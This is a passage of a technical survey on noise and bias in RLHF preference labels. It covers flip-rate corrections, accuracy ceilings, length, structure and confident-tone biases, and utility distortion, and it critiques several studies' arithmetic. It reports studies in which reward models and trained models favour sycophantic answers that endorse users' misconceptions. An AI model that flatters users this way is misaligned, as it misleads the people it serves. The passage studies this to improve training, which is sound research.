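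Even when the learned scores rank the answers correctly, the gaps between them are too small. If 90% of careful labellers favour A, the Bradley–Terry gap should be log 9 = 2.20. If 20% of labels are randomly flipped, A's share falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05. At λ = 1, with a starting policy that writes both answers equally often, the trained policy will write A 2.8 times as often as B instead of nine. More labels won't fix this. Rescaling all the scores won't either, because flips shrink large gaps by a greater percentage than small ones. A gap of 0.41 loses about 40%, while a gap of 4.6 loses about 70%. With enough labels, a learner can therefore recover the correct order despite random flips, but it can't recover the correct gaps unless it accounts for the flips.

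### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the developer knows ε, a change to the loss function can undo the compression. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) apply such a change to DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*. Let ℓ(A) be the ordinary loss when the label favours A, and ℓ(B) the loss when it favours B. For a label that favours A, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(A) − ε ℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε),

with A and B swapped for a label that favours B. If the correct label is A, the developer will see A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaging the two corrected losses gives

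[(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(A) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(A),

since the ℓ(B) terms cancel. With unlimited labels, training on noisy data then has the same minimum as training on clean data.

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 69%, so that ℓ(A) = 0.37 and ℓ(B) = 1.17. With ε = 20%, the corrected losses are 0.10 for a label that favours A and 1.44 for one that favours B. If the clean label favours A, the observed label favours A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.37, which equals the loss on the clean label.

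The correction makes the training signal more variable. It increases the difference between the two losses from 0.80 to 1.33, so individual labels pull harder in opposite directions. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained policy's shortfall still shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, but with an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). The number of labels needed therefore grows by the square of that factor, the same increase as before.

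At ε = 50%, the formula divides by zero. No other correction could help, because each label is equally likely to favor either answer, regardless of which is better. Above 50%, the labels become useful again if the developer knows that most of them are reversed.

The flip rate ε is hard to determine because different values can produce the same label frequency. If 74% of labels favour A, perhaps 90% of careful labellers prefer A and a fifth of the labels were flipped, or perhaps 74% prefer A and no labels were flipped. The corrected gap is 2.20 in the first case and 1.05 in the second.

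### Accuracy ceilings on noisy test labels

Noise in the test labels also limits a model's measured accuracy. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues trained a small model on the designers' choices and report 61.1% accuracy. They compare this with a ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as the "leave-one-out" accuracy of a single designer against the majority of the other four.

The 74.1% is too high for that description. Their formula divides the number of votes on the winning side by five, so each designer's own vote helps to make the majority. The panels split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%, which gives

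0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741.

By the same formula, five people tossing coins would score 0.69. A leave-one-out test compares each designer with the other four. When the panel splits 3–2, a designer in the majority is compared with a 2–2 tie, and a designer in the minority disagrees with a 3–1 majority. If a tie counts as half, 3–2 pairs contribute 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the total falls to 0.60. The trained model is therefore about as good at predicting the panel as another designer would be, rather than 13 points worse.

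A model could score higher than 74.1%. If 69.5% of all designers preferred the same image in each pair, panels of five would split 5–0 on 16.5% of pairs, 4–1 on 38.6% and 3–2 on 44.9%, which is close to the observed splits. A model that always picked the more popular image would then match the panel's majority 83% of the time. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues treat any accuracy above 78% as suspect and most likely the result of test data leaking into training, but under these assumptions a very good model could exceed 78% without leakage.

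Qu and colleagues try to correct their test result for label noise. Their scoring formula for itineraries agreed with the experts 60.3% of the time, and they estimate that it would agree with noise-free labels 68.9% of the time. These two figures are consistent if each test label is as reliable as one expert, 83.9%. But the test labels are majority votes of three experts, which under the same assumptions are about 96% reliable when a majority exists. Redoing the calculation with that reliability gives about 62%, which removes most of the apparent improvement.

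Even a perfect ranker disagrees with some noisy labels, so none of these ceilings on agreement limits accuracy on the latent target. If the developer cares about ticket sales, a model that perfectly predicts the designers' majority could still be poor at predicting which poster sells more.

### When noise leaves a floor

As the previous section showed, if the labels on some pairs are flipped more than half the time, some error remains no matter how many labels are collected, even when the overall flip rate is low. These errors don't average to zero, so they don't count as pure noise.

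Uneven noise can also cause a permanent error when every flip rate is below one half. Take three answers whose true order is A, B, C. A is long and technical, so labellers nearly guess whenever it appears, while B is plainly better than C. The label shares are:

| Comparison | Labels for the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 51% |
| A against C | 55% |
| B against C | 99% |

The majority is right in all three comparisons. But if all three are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by the sum of their win rates, which is 1.06 for A, 1.48 for B and 0.46 for C. It puts B first and predicts that B beats A about 65% of the time, although 51% of the labels on that pair favour A. Even unlimited labels won't change this, because the model has only two independent score gaps to fit three frequencies, and minimizing the logistic loss gets the closest comparison wrong.

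Minimizing a loss that only counts misordered pairs would give the correct order. That order contradicts 49%, 45% and 1% of the labels, a total of 95 points, while putting B first contradicts 97 points.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, study a smooth version of this counting loss called Soft-TAC. It is symmetric, meaning that a model's loss if the label favours A and its loss if the label favours B always add up to the same constant C. If the flip rate on a pair is η and the loss on the clean label is ℓ, the average noisy loss is

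(1 − η)ℓ + η(C − ℓ) = (1 − 2η)ℓ + ηC.

Noise gives each pair a weight of 1 − 2η, which is positive as long as η is below one half. A model with zero loss on every clean label therefore also has the lowest possible noisy loss. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for the limit in which Soft-TAC becomes a pure count. The logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, has no such guarantee.

The argument holds only if some model can fit all the clean labels. If none can, changing the weights on the pairs may change which pairs the best model gets wrong, and noise can cause error that more labels won't remove, even with a symmetric loss.

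The experimental evidence for switching loss functions is mixed. Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models on 148 human comparisons of landings in the simulator Lunar Lander. Agents trained with Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for agents trained with cross-entropy rewards, but with ten reward models per method, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The two methods produced almost equal results in a simulated hopping task.

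Soft-TAC did much better than cross-entropy in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the reward model had a single adjustable weight, for progress along the track. Training with Soft-TAC set this weight to 7.0, and the resulting agents averaged a best lap of 271 seconds. With cross-entropy, the weight was 0.5 and the average was 278 seconds. Muslimani and colleagues attribute the difference to comparisons that the model got wrong, whose large gradients stopped cross-entropy from raising the weight. But the labels came from recorded lap times, so they contained no human noise. The result therefore shows that cross-entropy is sensitive to labels the model can't fit, whether or not those labels are errors. Soft-TAC largely ignores labels that contradict a confident prediction, which would be a drawback if the labels were right.

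The travel data are a small test on real human labels. Qu and colleagues chose the 13 weights of their scoring formula by searching for the values that ordered the most pairs correctly, which amounts to minimizing a counting loss. These weights reached 60.3% agreement with the experts, compared with 58.2% for a Bradley–Terry fit to the same features.

### Experiments that add noise on purpose

In noise-injection experiments, researchers corrupt a known share of the labels and measure how performance falls. "50% noise" can mean quite different things in different papers.

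In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on graded comparisons, in which labellers rate the difference between two answers on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Their method learns the boundaries between the grades. Without added noise, it scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

Moving labels by one grade left the score between 0.808 and 0.846, even when every label was corrupted. A one-grade move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so most labels still favored the same option.

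They also replaced labels with random grades. Performance matched the clean baseline with 25% of labels replaced, and the model still learned something useful with 50% replaced. But of the seven grades, only three reverse a given preference, while three keep its direction and one is a tie. Replacing 50% of the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of them, so the experiment doesn't show that reward models can learn from labels that are wrong half the time. At a flip rate of about 21%, theory predicts that the preference order survives but learning it takes more labels.

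Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, generated 2,000 comparisons from the true reward, flipped some of the labels, and trained simulated robots on them. Performance declined gradually as they added flips, and at 20% their method still beat the other methods they tested. By the formula above, 2,000 labels with 20% flips are about as informative as 720 clean ones for close calls. In a separate test with clean labels, cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%, so one would expect a mild decline. As the flip rate neared 50%, every preference-based method they tested performed worse.

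Both experiments corrupted labels regardless of their content, so they test the kind of noise that more data can remove. We can learn little from them about human errors that cluster on particular pairs.

### Labels that contradict the reward more than half the time

Yang and colleagues also examined two sets of real human labels for a task in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the task's programmed reward 60% of the time in the "pen-human" set and 55% of the time in the "pen-cloned" set. They describe the labels as exceptionally noisy and say this limited their method's performance.

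Random flips can't explain a true rate of disagreement with the reward above 50%, since they only move agreement towards an even split. If the rates are real, the people who labelled these clips must have followed some standard that partly conflicts with the reward.

But each set has only 100 comparisons, according to *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which uses the same data. The 95% confidence intervals for the contradiction rate are roughly 50% to 69% for pen-human and 45% to 64% for pen-cloned. Pooling the two gives 115 contradictions out of 200, and random guessing would produce a split at least that lopsided about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the labels really oppose the reward, and pure guessing remains a plausible explanation.

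The labellers probably weren't guessing, though. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which produced the labels, had its own researchers compare the clips because they knew the tasks well and were expected to provide cleaner data than crowdworkers. It also found high disagreement between their labels and reward-based ones on other robot tasks. In at least one case, a maze task, the human was right because they could see which way the robot was heading, which the reward for that short clip didn't capture. The pen task's rewards are sparse as well, so they may be a poor guide to which of two short clips shows better progress.

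The performance of trained policies doesn't establish whether the labels were informative. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned, while another method trained on the same labels scored 5 and 14. But for this task Yang and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate recorded behaviour, which can work well even if the labels are useless. Returns also vary a lot between episodes. In tests for *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), they ranged from about −4 to 179, and most methods had similar averages.

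We could learn more by having several new people independently judge the same 200 pairs. If they split about evenly on most pairs, the original labels were probably noise. If they mostly agreed with the original labels, the labellers share a standard that differs from the reward, and someone would have to decide whether that standard or the reward is the target.

### Models that outperform their labellers

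A model trained on noisy labels can be more accurate than the people who produced them. If the errors are random, a model that learns the general pattern instead of memorising the training labels cannot predict them, so it averages them out. The image classifier trained on the noisy CIFAR-10N labels was more accurate than the annotators.

Labellers' errors usually have some pattern, though. Suppose a labeller gets 20% of pairs wrong, 12% through random slips and 8% by always choosing the longer answer on a certain kind of question. A capable model trained on these labels can learn to avoid the slips, but it will also learn the preference for length, so its accuracy will level off at 92%, 12 points above the labeller's. Outperforming the labeller therefore doesn't prove that the remaining error is reducible.

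In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a weak model in place of the human labeller. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model and added a loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5. They had much less success with preference labels. Reward models trained on a weak model's choices without special techniques recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on the correct labels.

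The outcome depends partly on how the teacher's errors relate to what the student already knows. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that students gained more when their knowledge complemented their teacher's. They also found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which leaves a student fewer chances to correct its teacher.

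## Systematic preference bias: errors that judges share

Averaging over many judges removes the mistakes that differ from one judge to the next, but not a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Why a shared lean fits the model perfectly

Suppose each answer y has a true quality q(y), and labellers add a bonus b for each unit of some feature φ(y), such as a hundred words of length. They then choose A over B with probability

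P(A chosen over B) = σ([q(A) + bφ(A)] − [q(B) + bφ(B)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score r(y) = q(y) + bφ(y). With unlimited labels, a flexible enough reward model learns this sum and treats the bonus as part of the quality. Uneven noise can produce choice frequencies that no set of scores matches, but a fixed bonus can't be detected from a poor fit because it leaves the log-odds consistent. The log-odds of choosing A over B plus the log-odds of choosing B over C still equal the log-odds of choosing A over C.

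Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A gives the time in two sentences and has a quality score of 1.0. Answer B is 300 words longer and has a quality score of 0.6 because it gives a history of egg timers before the cooking time. Labellers who ignored length would choose A 60% of the time. If they instead add 0.2 to an answer's score for every extra hundred words, B's score rises to 1.2 and they choose B 55% of the time.

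In this example, collecting more labels makes the result worse. The chance that the majority favours B is 55% with one label, about 84% with 101 labels and 99.9% with 1,001.

As with the earlier bonus for a friendly tone, a shared bias changes the order of a pair only when the bonus it adds exceeds the quality gap. The ranking error therefore depends on both the size of the bias and how many pairs are close in quality.

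### Length and formatting

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that people preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of 19,600 comparisons of long answers to questions.

A 55.7% win rate for longer answers is compatible with a large error floor or with none. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, and quality gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The win rate then implies that judges give the longer answer a bonus of about 0.27, which makes them prefer the worse answer in about 11% of pairs. But if longer answers are better by 0.27 on average, they win just as often without any bias, and the floor is zero.

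The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on these labels predicted 61.5% of choices correctly. When it scored sets of eight answers to the same question, the scores correlated with length at 0.72. Part of this dependence came from the training rather than the labellers. When the team added artificial comparisons in which an answer to the question beat an answer to some other question, the correlation with length fell to 0.35, while accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%.

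Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual comparisons during training. The reward model's predictions stayed uncertain for most of them, and in most of the comparisons it learned to predict confidently, the preferred response was the longer one. Length is easier to learn than accuracy or relevance, so a reward model can exaggerate a small preference for longer responses in its labels. Better training can remove the exaggeration but not the preference already in the labels.

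*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes the length bias in human preferences as consistent but modest. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, people preferred longer answers slightly more than AI judges did. This preference grew with the difference in length, then shrank once the difference passed 100 words. Annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, favoured longer answers when the difference was moderate and shorter ones when it was very large. Treating length bias as a constant bonus per word is therefore a simplification.

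Reward models also still tend to score longer answers higher. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the scores of three reward models with about 8 billion parameters each had correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 with answer length on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Some of that correlation may reflect better answers, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user asked for.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a popular collection of training data for reward models. An answer won 65.5% of the time when it alone used a list or similar structure, and 54.4% of the time when it alone used technical jargon. The paper describes these choices as human, but the collection also includes synthetic datasets.

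Such counts can't show whether judges like lists or something that tends to come with lists. To isolate each feature, the team had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature, then rewrite the result back into a plain version, so that both versions had been rewritten by the model. They did this for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

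Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. When the rest of the answer stayed the same, people slightly disfavoured these features, while the reward model favoured them. Structure was the exception, with the reward models' preference for lists close to people's.

If these results generalise, much of what looks like shared human bias in a reward model is a false inference from data in which good answers also happen to be long or technical. Labels on well-chosen pairs could correct that inference, so it isn't part of the error floor. However, with 100 pairs per feature, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Some rewrites were also extreme, such as one that replaced "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". People who dislike that may still be impressed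 by milder jargon.

### Confident tone

A confident tone can make mistakes harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer in different styles, including an authoritative one and a cautious one, and collected judgements on 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers themselves.

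| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. Cautious answers had fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they had the most.

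The percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles, and knew what they were testing. The study also used ratings and error marks, not pairwise labels. Still, someone who misses the errors in a confident answer will probably also choose it too often in a comparison. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though this may be partly because models sound surer when they give better answers.

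### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people favor it when labeling answers. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict which answer people had chosen.

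The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held constant, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though truthfulness also helped an answer win.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against one that explained the mistake. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that were harder to recognise. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic answer to a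 correction with an explanation 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that pooling the judgements of more people could reduce sycophancy. This works when most people would choose the response that corrects a false belief. But if a misconception fools 60% of labellers, a bigger panel is more likely to endorse it than a smaller one.

Agreement is often the right response, however, so a preference for it is not always a bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both how strongly an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a set of 299 test cases, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The team applied it to three datasets:

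| Dataset | Who chose | Winner more agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed with the user equally. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as for valid factual claims, where they were about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that annotators generally prefer flattery.

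The exceptions are large, though. When a user of Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. One possible explanation is that Chatbot Arena's users judge replies to their own prompts, and flattery may sway the person being flattered more than a bystander. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the models that gave them again. The judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, who had not written the prompts, chose the flattering rewrite only about half the time. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

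Even if labellers reward agreement only when it is appropriate, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that this can happen when most users in a dataset make valid claims. More examples of invalid claims would correct the error, as long as labellers reject the agreeable answer in those cases.

### Familiar wording

People may also prefer text that sounds familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes 2025 research that named this preference "typicality bias" and identified it as one reason trained models write less varied text than the models they started from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, attributes the loss of variety to both annotators' choices and the training algorithm.

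One way to model judges' shared bias toward typical text is to add a bonus to each text's score, proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the starting model is ten times as likely to write the first. With a bonus of 0.1 per unit of log-probability, the first joke scores 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23 higher and wins 56% of comparisons.

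Judges who seem to prefer familiar wording may be responding to clarity instead. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that text sampled to be improbable is often incoherent, and that quality falls at both ends of the probability range. A fair test would need pairs that differ in familiarity but are equally clear and correct.

### Comparing the measured leans

Converting win rates to log-odds puts the leans on the same scale as quality. For agreeable answers, the win rates below leave out ties.

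| Feature | Data | Win rate | Equivalent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.23 |
| List or similar structure | Skywork | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| Jargon | Skywork | 54.4% | 0.18 |
| Matches the user's beliefs | HH-RLHF, other features held constant | up to about 56% | up to about 0.24 |
| More agreeable answer | HH-RLHF | 58.8% | 0.35 |
| More agreeable answer | Chatbot Arena | 58.9% | 0.36 |
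| More agreeable answer | Community Alignment | 52.5% | 0.10 |

If a lean of 0.24 is pure bias, it can overturn a quality advantage that would otherwise win up to 56% of votes, but not one that would win 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. Taken one at a time, then, the measured leans are mostly a risk in close comparisons. Except for the estimate that holds other features constant, the figures combine bias with any real difference in quality that accompanies the feature.

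### Raters under shared strain

Working conditions could also bias labellers in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that labellers under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Randomising the order of the answers cancels out tired labellers' habit of clicking on the left, but it would not remove this bias, which depends on the answers' content.

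In their model, a share f of labels comes from people in the altered state, which raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by δ. The overall probability becomes

p = p₀ + fδ,

where p₀ is the probability without the strain. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split of 0.50 becomes 0.53. A reward model that fits this frequency exactly gives the validating answer an advantage of log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12.

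The shift remains even if every labeller judges independently, because it changes the average. It is also small, and changes the majority only for pairs in which between 47% and 50% of unstrained labellers would choose the validating answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are more concerned about the same small advantage recurring across a class of prompts, where training the policy can enlarge it.

Similar conditions can also make labellers' errors resemble one another, which makes the shift harder to detect. If labellers work in groups of n and the correlation between the judgements of two people in a group is ρ, the number of labellers shrinks in effect by a factor of

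1 + (n − 1)ρ.

For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 labellers provide as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of an even split grows from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, which is more than twice the 3-point shift.

The arithmetic is sound, but none of the inputs comes from preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose f, δ and ρ for illustration, and they say nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF labellers. The documented evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material. The same strain may occur in preference labelling and may change people's choices, but both are still hypotheses.

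They suggest two tests of this hypothesis. If it is right, a labeller's preference for unconditional validation should grow with exposure to distressing material, and trained models should give such validation mostly on prompts about distress or loneliness. The first test needs labeller records that companies keep private. Outsiders can run the second, but a company could have produced the same result by deliberately training its model to be warm in those situations.

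### The two-world bound

A bias is especially hard to correct when it affects only some prompts and the developer doesn't know which. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies this problem with two imaginary worlds that differ only on a share α of contexts, which he calls hard. In these contexts, the best action in one world is the wrong action in the other, and γ is the average value a policy loses by following the other world's best actions. Labels on hard contexts deviate from an even split by ε, and labels elsewhere are coin flips.

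The paper's main theorem states that, after n queries, any learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε).

The product nα is the expected number of queries that land on hard contexts, and κ is the KL divergence between a label that favours one action with probability ½ + ε and one that favours it with probability ½ − ε. The proof sums this divergence over all the queries and converts the total into a minimum probability of picking the wrong world.

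If 5% of contexts are hard and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.25γ with no labels, 0.17γ with 100 and 0.004γ with 1,000. It approaches zero as labels accumulate. The theorem therefore describes how many labels are needed to reduce the error and doesn't establish an error floor, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

The set-up, however, implies something different from the theorem. Gaikwad specifies that labels on hard contexts favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. Let ε = 0.1, and suppose A is better in the first world and B in the second. In the first world, the better action gets 60% of labels, so A gets 60%. In the second, the better action gets 40%, so B gets 40% and A again gets 60%. The labels are therefore distributed identically in both worlds and carry no information about which one is real. The proof nevertheless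 counts each label on a hard context as evidence.

Taken literally, the set-up therefore has a permanent floor on loss. If there are two actions and the stakes are equal in both worlds, any policy loses at least γ/2 in one of the worlds, by the earlier result about targets with identical label distributions. To match the formula, 60% of labels would have to favour A in the first world and 40% in the second. Most labels would then favour the better action in both worlds, and the problem would be weak evidence instead of bias.

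Gaikwad's remedy is a "calibration oracle", a device that flags the hard contexts so that the learner can concentrate its queries on them. To bring the expected loss down to η, the learner needs to draw at most about

log(γ/η) / (2αε²)

contexts. In the example above, reducing the loss to a hundredth of γ takes about 230 labels on flagged contexts, and finding that many flagged contexts means looking through about 4,600.

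This works in the version where labels tend to favour the better action. But in the literal version, a flag that only marks a context as hard doesn't help, since 60% of the labels on flagged contexts favour A in both worlds. The learner also needs to be told whether labellers are usually right or wrong there. If they are usually wrong, it can reverse their majority. In this simple model, one trustworthy answer on a hard context would show whether to reverse the majority on all of them, because the better action differs between the two worlds in every one. Real biases may point in different directions on different prompts, so a developer would need more checks.

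The bound also doesn't measure the error that comes from not knowing where the bias is. Both worlds have the same hard contexts, so a learner designed for these two worlds can know them in advance. A real developer who guesses the affected prompts wrongly and reverses their labels will spoil good labels, and estimating the resulting error would require a different analysis.

### Biases that reinforce one another

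Some labelling tasks ask people to judge on someone else's behalf. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, for example, chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related task, in which people estimate how a particular group would judge something, and distinguishes two biases. An annotator may have a distorted picture of who belongs to the group (representation bias), and may distort that picture further when turning it into a judgement (processing bias).

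If the average biases are r and s, the squared error they cause together is (r + s)², which includes the cross term 2rs. The same kind of term made Rodriguez Dominguez's three-part sum fail. Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic. A male annotator estimating that share thinks mostly of women who are hard to offend, which lowers his estimate by 10 percentage points, and his own high threshold for offence lowers it by another 10. He answers 40%, so the squared error is 400, twice the sum of their separate squared errors, 200.

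Amin and colleagues expect the two biases to align when people judge another group, because an annotator's social circle and personal norms often have the same origin. They tested this on 120 online comments. At least 50 members of each target group said whether they found a comment toxic. Separate annotators estimated what percentage would, and their estimates tended to be too low. Their errors were larger when they estimated the other gender's views, especially when women estimated men's.

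This pattern is consistent with reinforcing biases but doesn't prove them. The experiment measured the total error, not r and s separately, and a single larger bias could produce the same result. Participants also estimated a percentage rather than choosing between two answers.

In pairwise labels, biases that favor the same answer would reinforce each other, and this would matter most when the two answers are nearly tied. If answer A is better than answer B by 0.3, a bonus of 0.2 for B's length or for its confident tone isn't enough alone to make B win, but the two bonuses together put B ahead by 0.1. Testing each bias separately would miss this reversal.

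Amin and colleagues also calculate what remains when many annotators judge the same item. If each annotator's error has variance V around the shared bias μ, and the correlation between two annotators' errors is ρ, the average of k estimates has an expected squared error of

μ² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V/k.

Only the last term goes to zero as k grows. The ρV term is a floor if all annotators come from the same pool. If the correlation exists because people in one workplace or social circle resemble each other, recruiting from many of them can reduce it. The μ² term remains as long as all the pools have the same average bias.

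### When a lean is a real preference

Some of these biases may be part of what people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them explicitly. If the goal is to satisfy users, and users like detail, a reward model that ignores length will be wrong.

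The usual evidence for this reply is that removing length bias makes a reward model less accurate. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of removing length bias lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

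But these tests measure agreement with the annotators, and even a perfect judge of quality loses accuracy when annotators share a bias, as the earlier example of a lean on one pair in ten showed. We would expect the drop whether the lean is a bias or a real preference. A later section proves that we can't tell the two apart from the labels alone, so the evidence has to come from outside them.

The developer first has to say what the target is. After that, several kinds of evidence could decide a case:

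- **Matched rewrites.** If people still choose the longer version when the extra words add no information, they are responding to length itself. If they choose it only when it adds useful detail, length was a sign of something they value.
- **Outcomes.** People could use the answers to fix a bug or cook a meal. If longer answers don't help them do it better, a preference for length is a bias with respect to usefulness.
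- **Informed second choices.** Labellers could choose again after learning which claims are false or which paragraphs repeat earlier ones. A choice that changes probably rested on a mistake, while one that survives is more likely to be a real preference.

By these standards, the case for calling a preference a bias is strongest for confident tone. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to find factual errors, and the crowdworkers' ranking of the styles by error did not match the researchers' own count. That is a mistake regardless of taste. Persuasive answers that endorse a misconception are also clear failures when the target is truth.

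A preference for lists and other structure is harder to classify as an error, because that depends on what the developer wants. People and reward models both favoured structure in Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched rewrites, so the preference is probably not just a side effect of better content. Someone who prefers lists because they are easy to scan is expressing a real preference about reading. But if the developer wants readers to understand an argument, a comprehension test could show that the same preference is a bias.

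## Semantic distortion: a choice does not say how strong the preference is

Preference labels can leave a lasting error even when users make no mistakes and have no biases. Suppose an AI system can answer a question in two ways, and every user correctly picks the answer they like better. Let utility be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much an answer is worth to a user.

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Choice |
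|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 | B |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 | 60% choose A |

If the latent target is average utility, B is a much better answer than A. But A gets 60% of the labels, so a reward model trained on them scores A higher. A user who would gain 0.1 from A has the same influence as one who would lose 0.8 from it.

A very different population would produce the same labels. Suppose 60% of users value A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, while the other 40% value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. A again gets 60% of the labels, but now it has the higher average value, 0.74 against 0.30. The labels alone don't distinguish the two populations. Always writing A loses 0.26 in the first, and always writing B loses 0.44 in the second. The mixture with the smallest worst-case loss writes B 37% of the time and loses 0.16 in either population, so no method can guarantee a smaller loss,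 however many labels it has.

### When hesitation reveals strength

Noise can help here. People with a weak preference may hesitate and choose differently on another day, while people with a strong one rarely do. The Bradley–Terry model describes this if we apply it to each user separately: a user chooses A with probability σ(c(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that user's utility and c is the choice sharpness, which sets how reliably the choice follows the utility difference. In the first population, A's share of the labels is then

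0.6 · σ(0.1c) + 0.4 · σ(−0.8c).

| Choice sharpness c | A's supporters who choose A | B's supporters who choose B | A's share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 69% | 44% |
| 5 | 62% | 98% | 38% |
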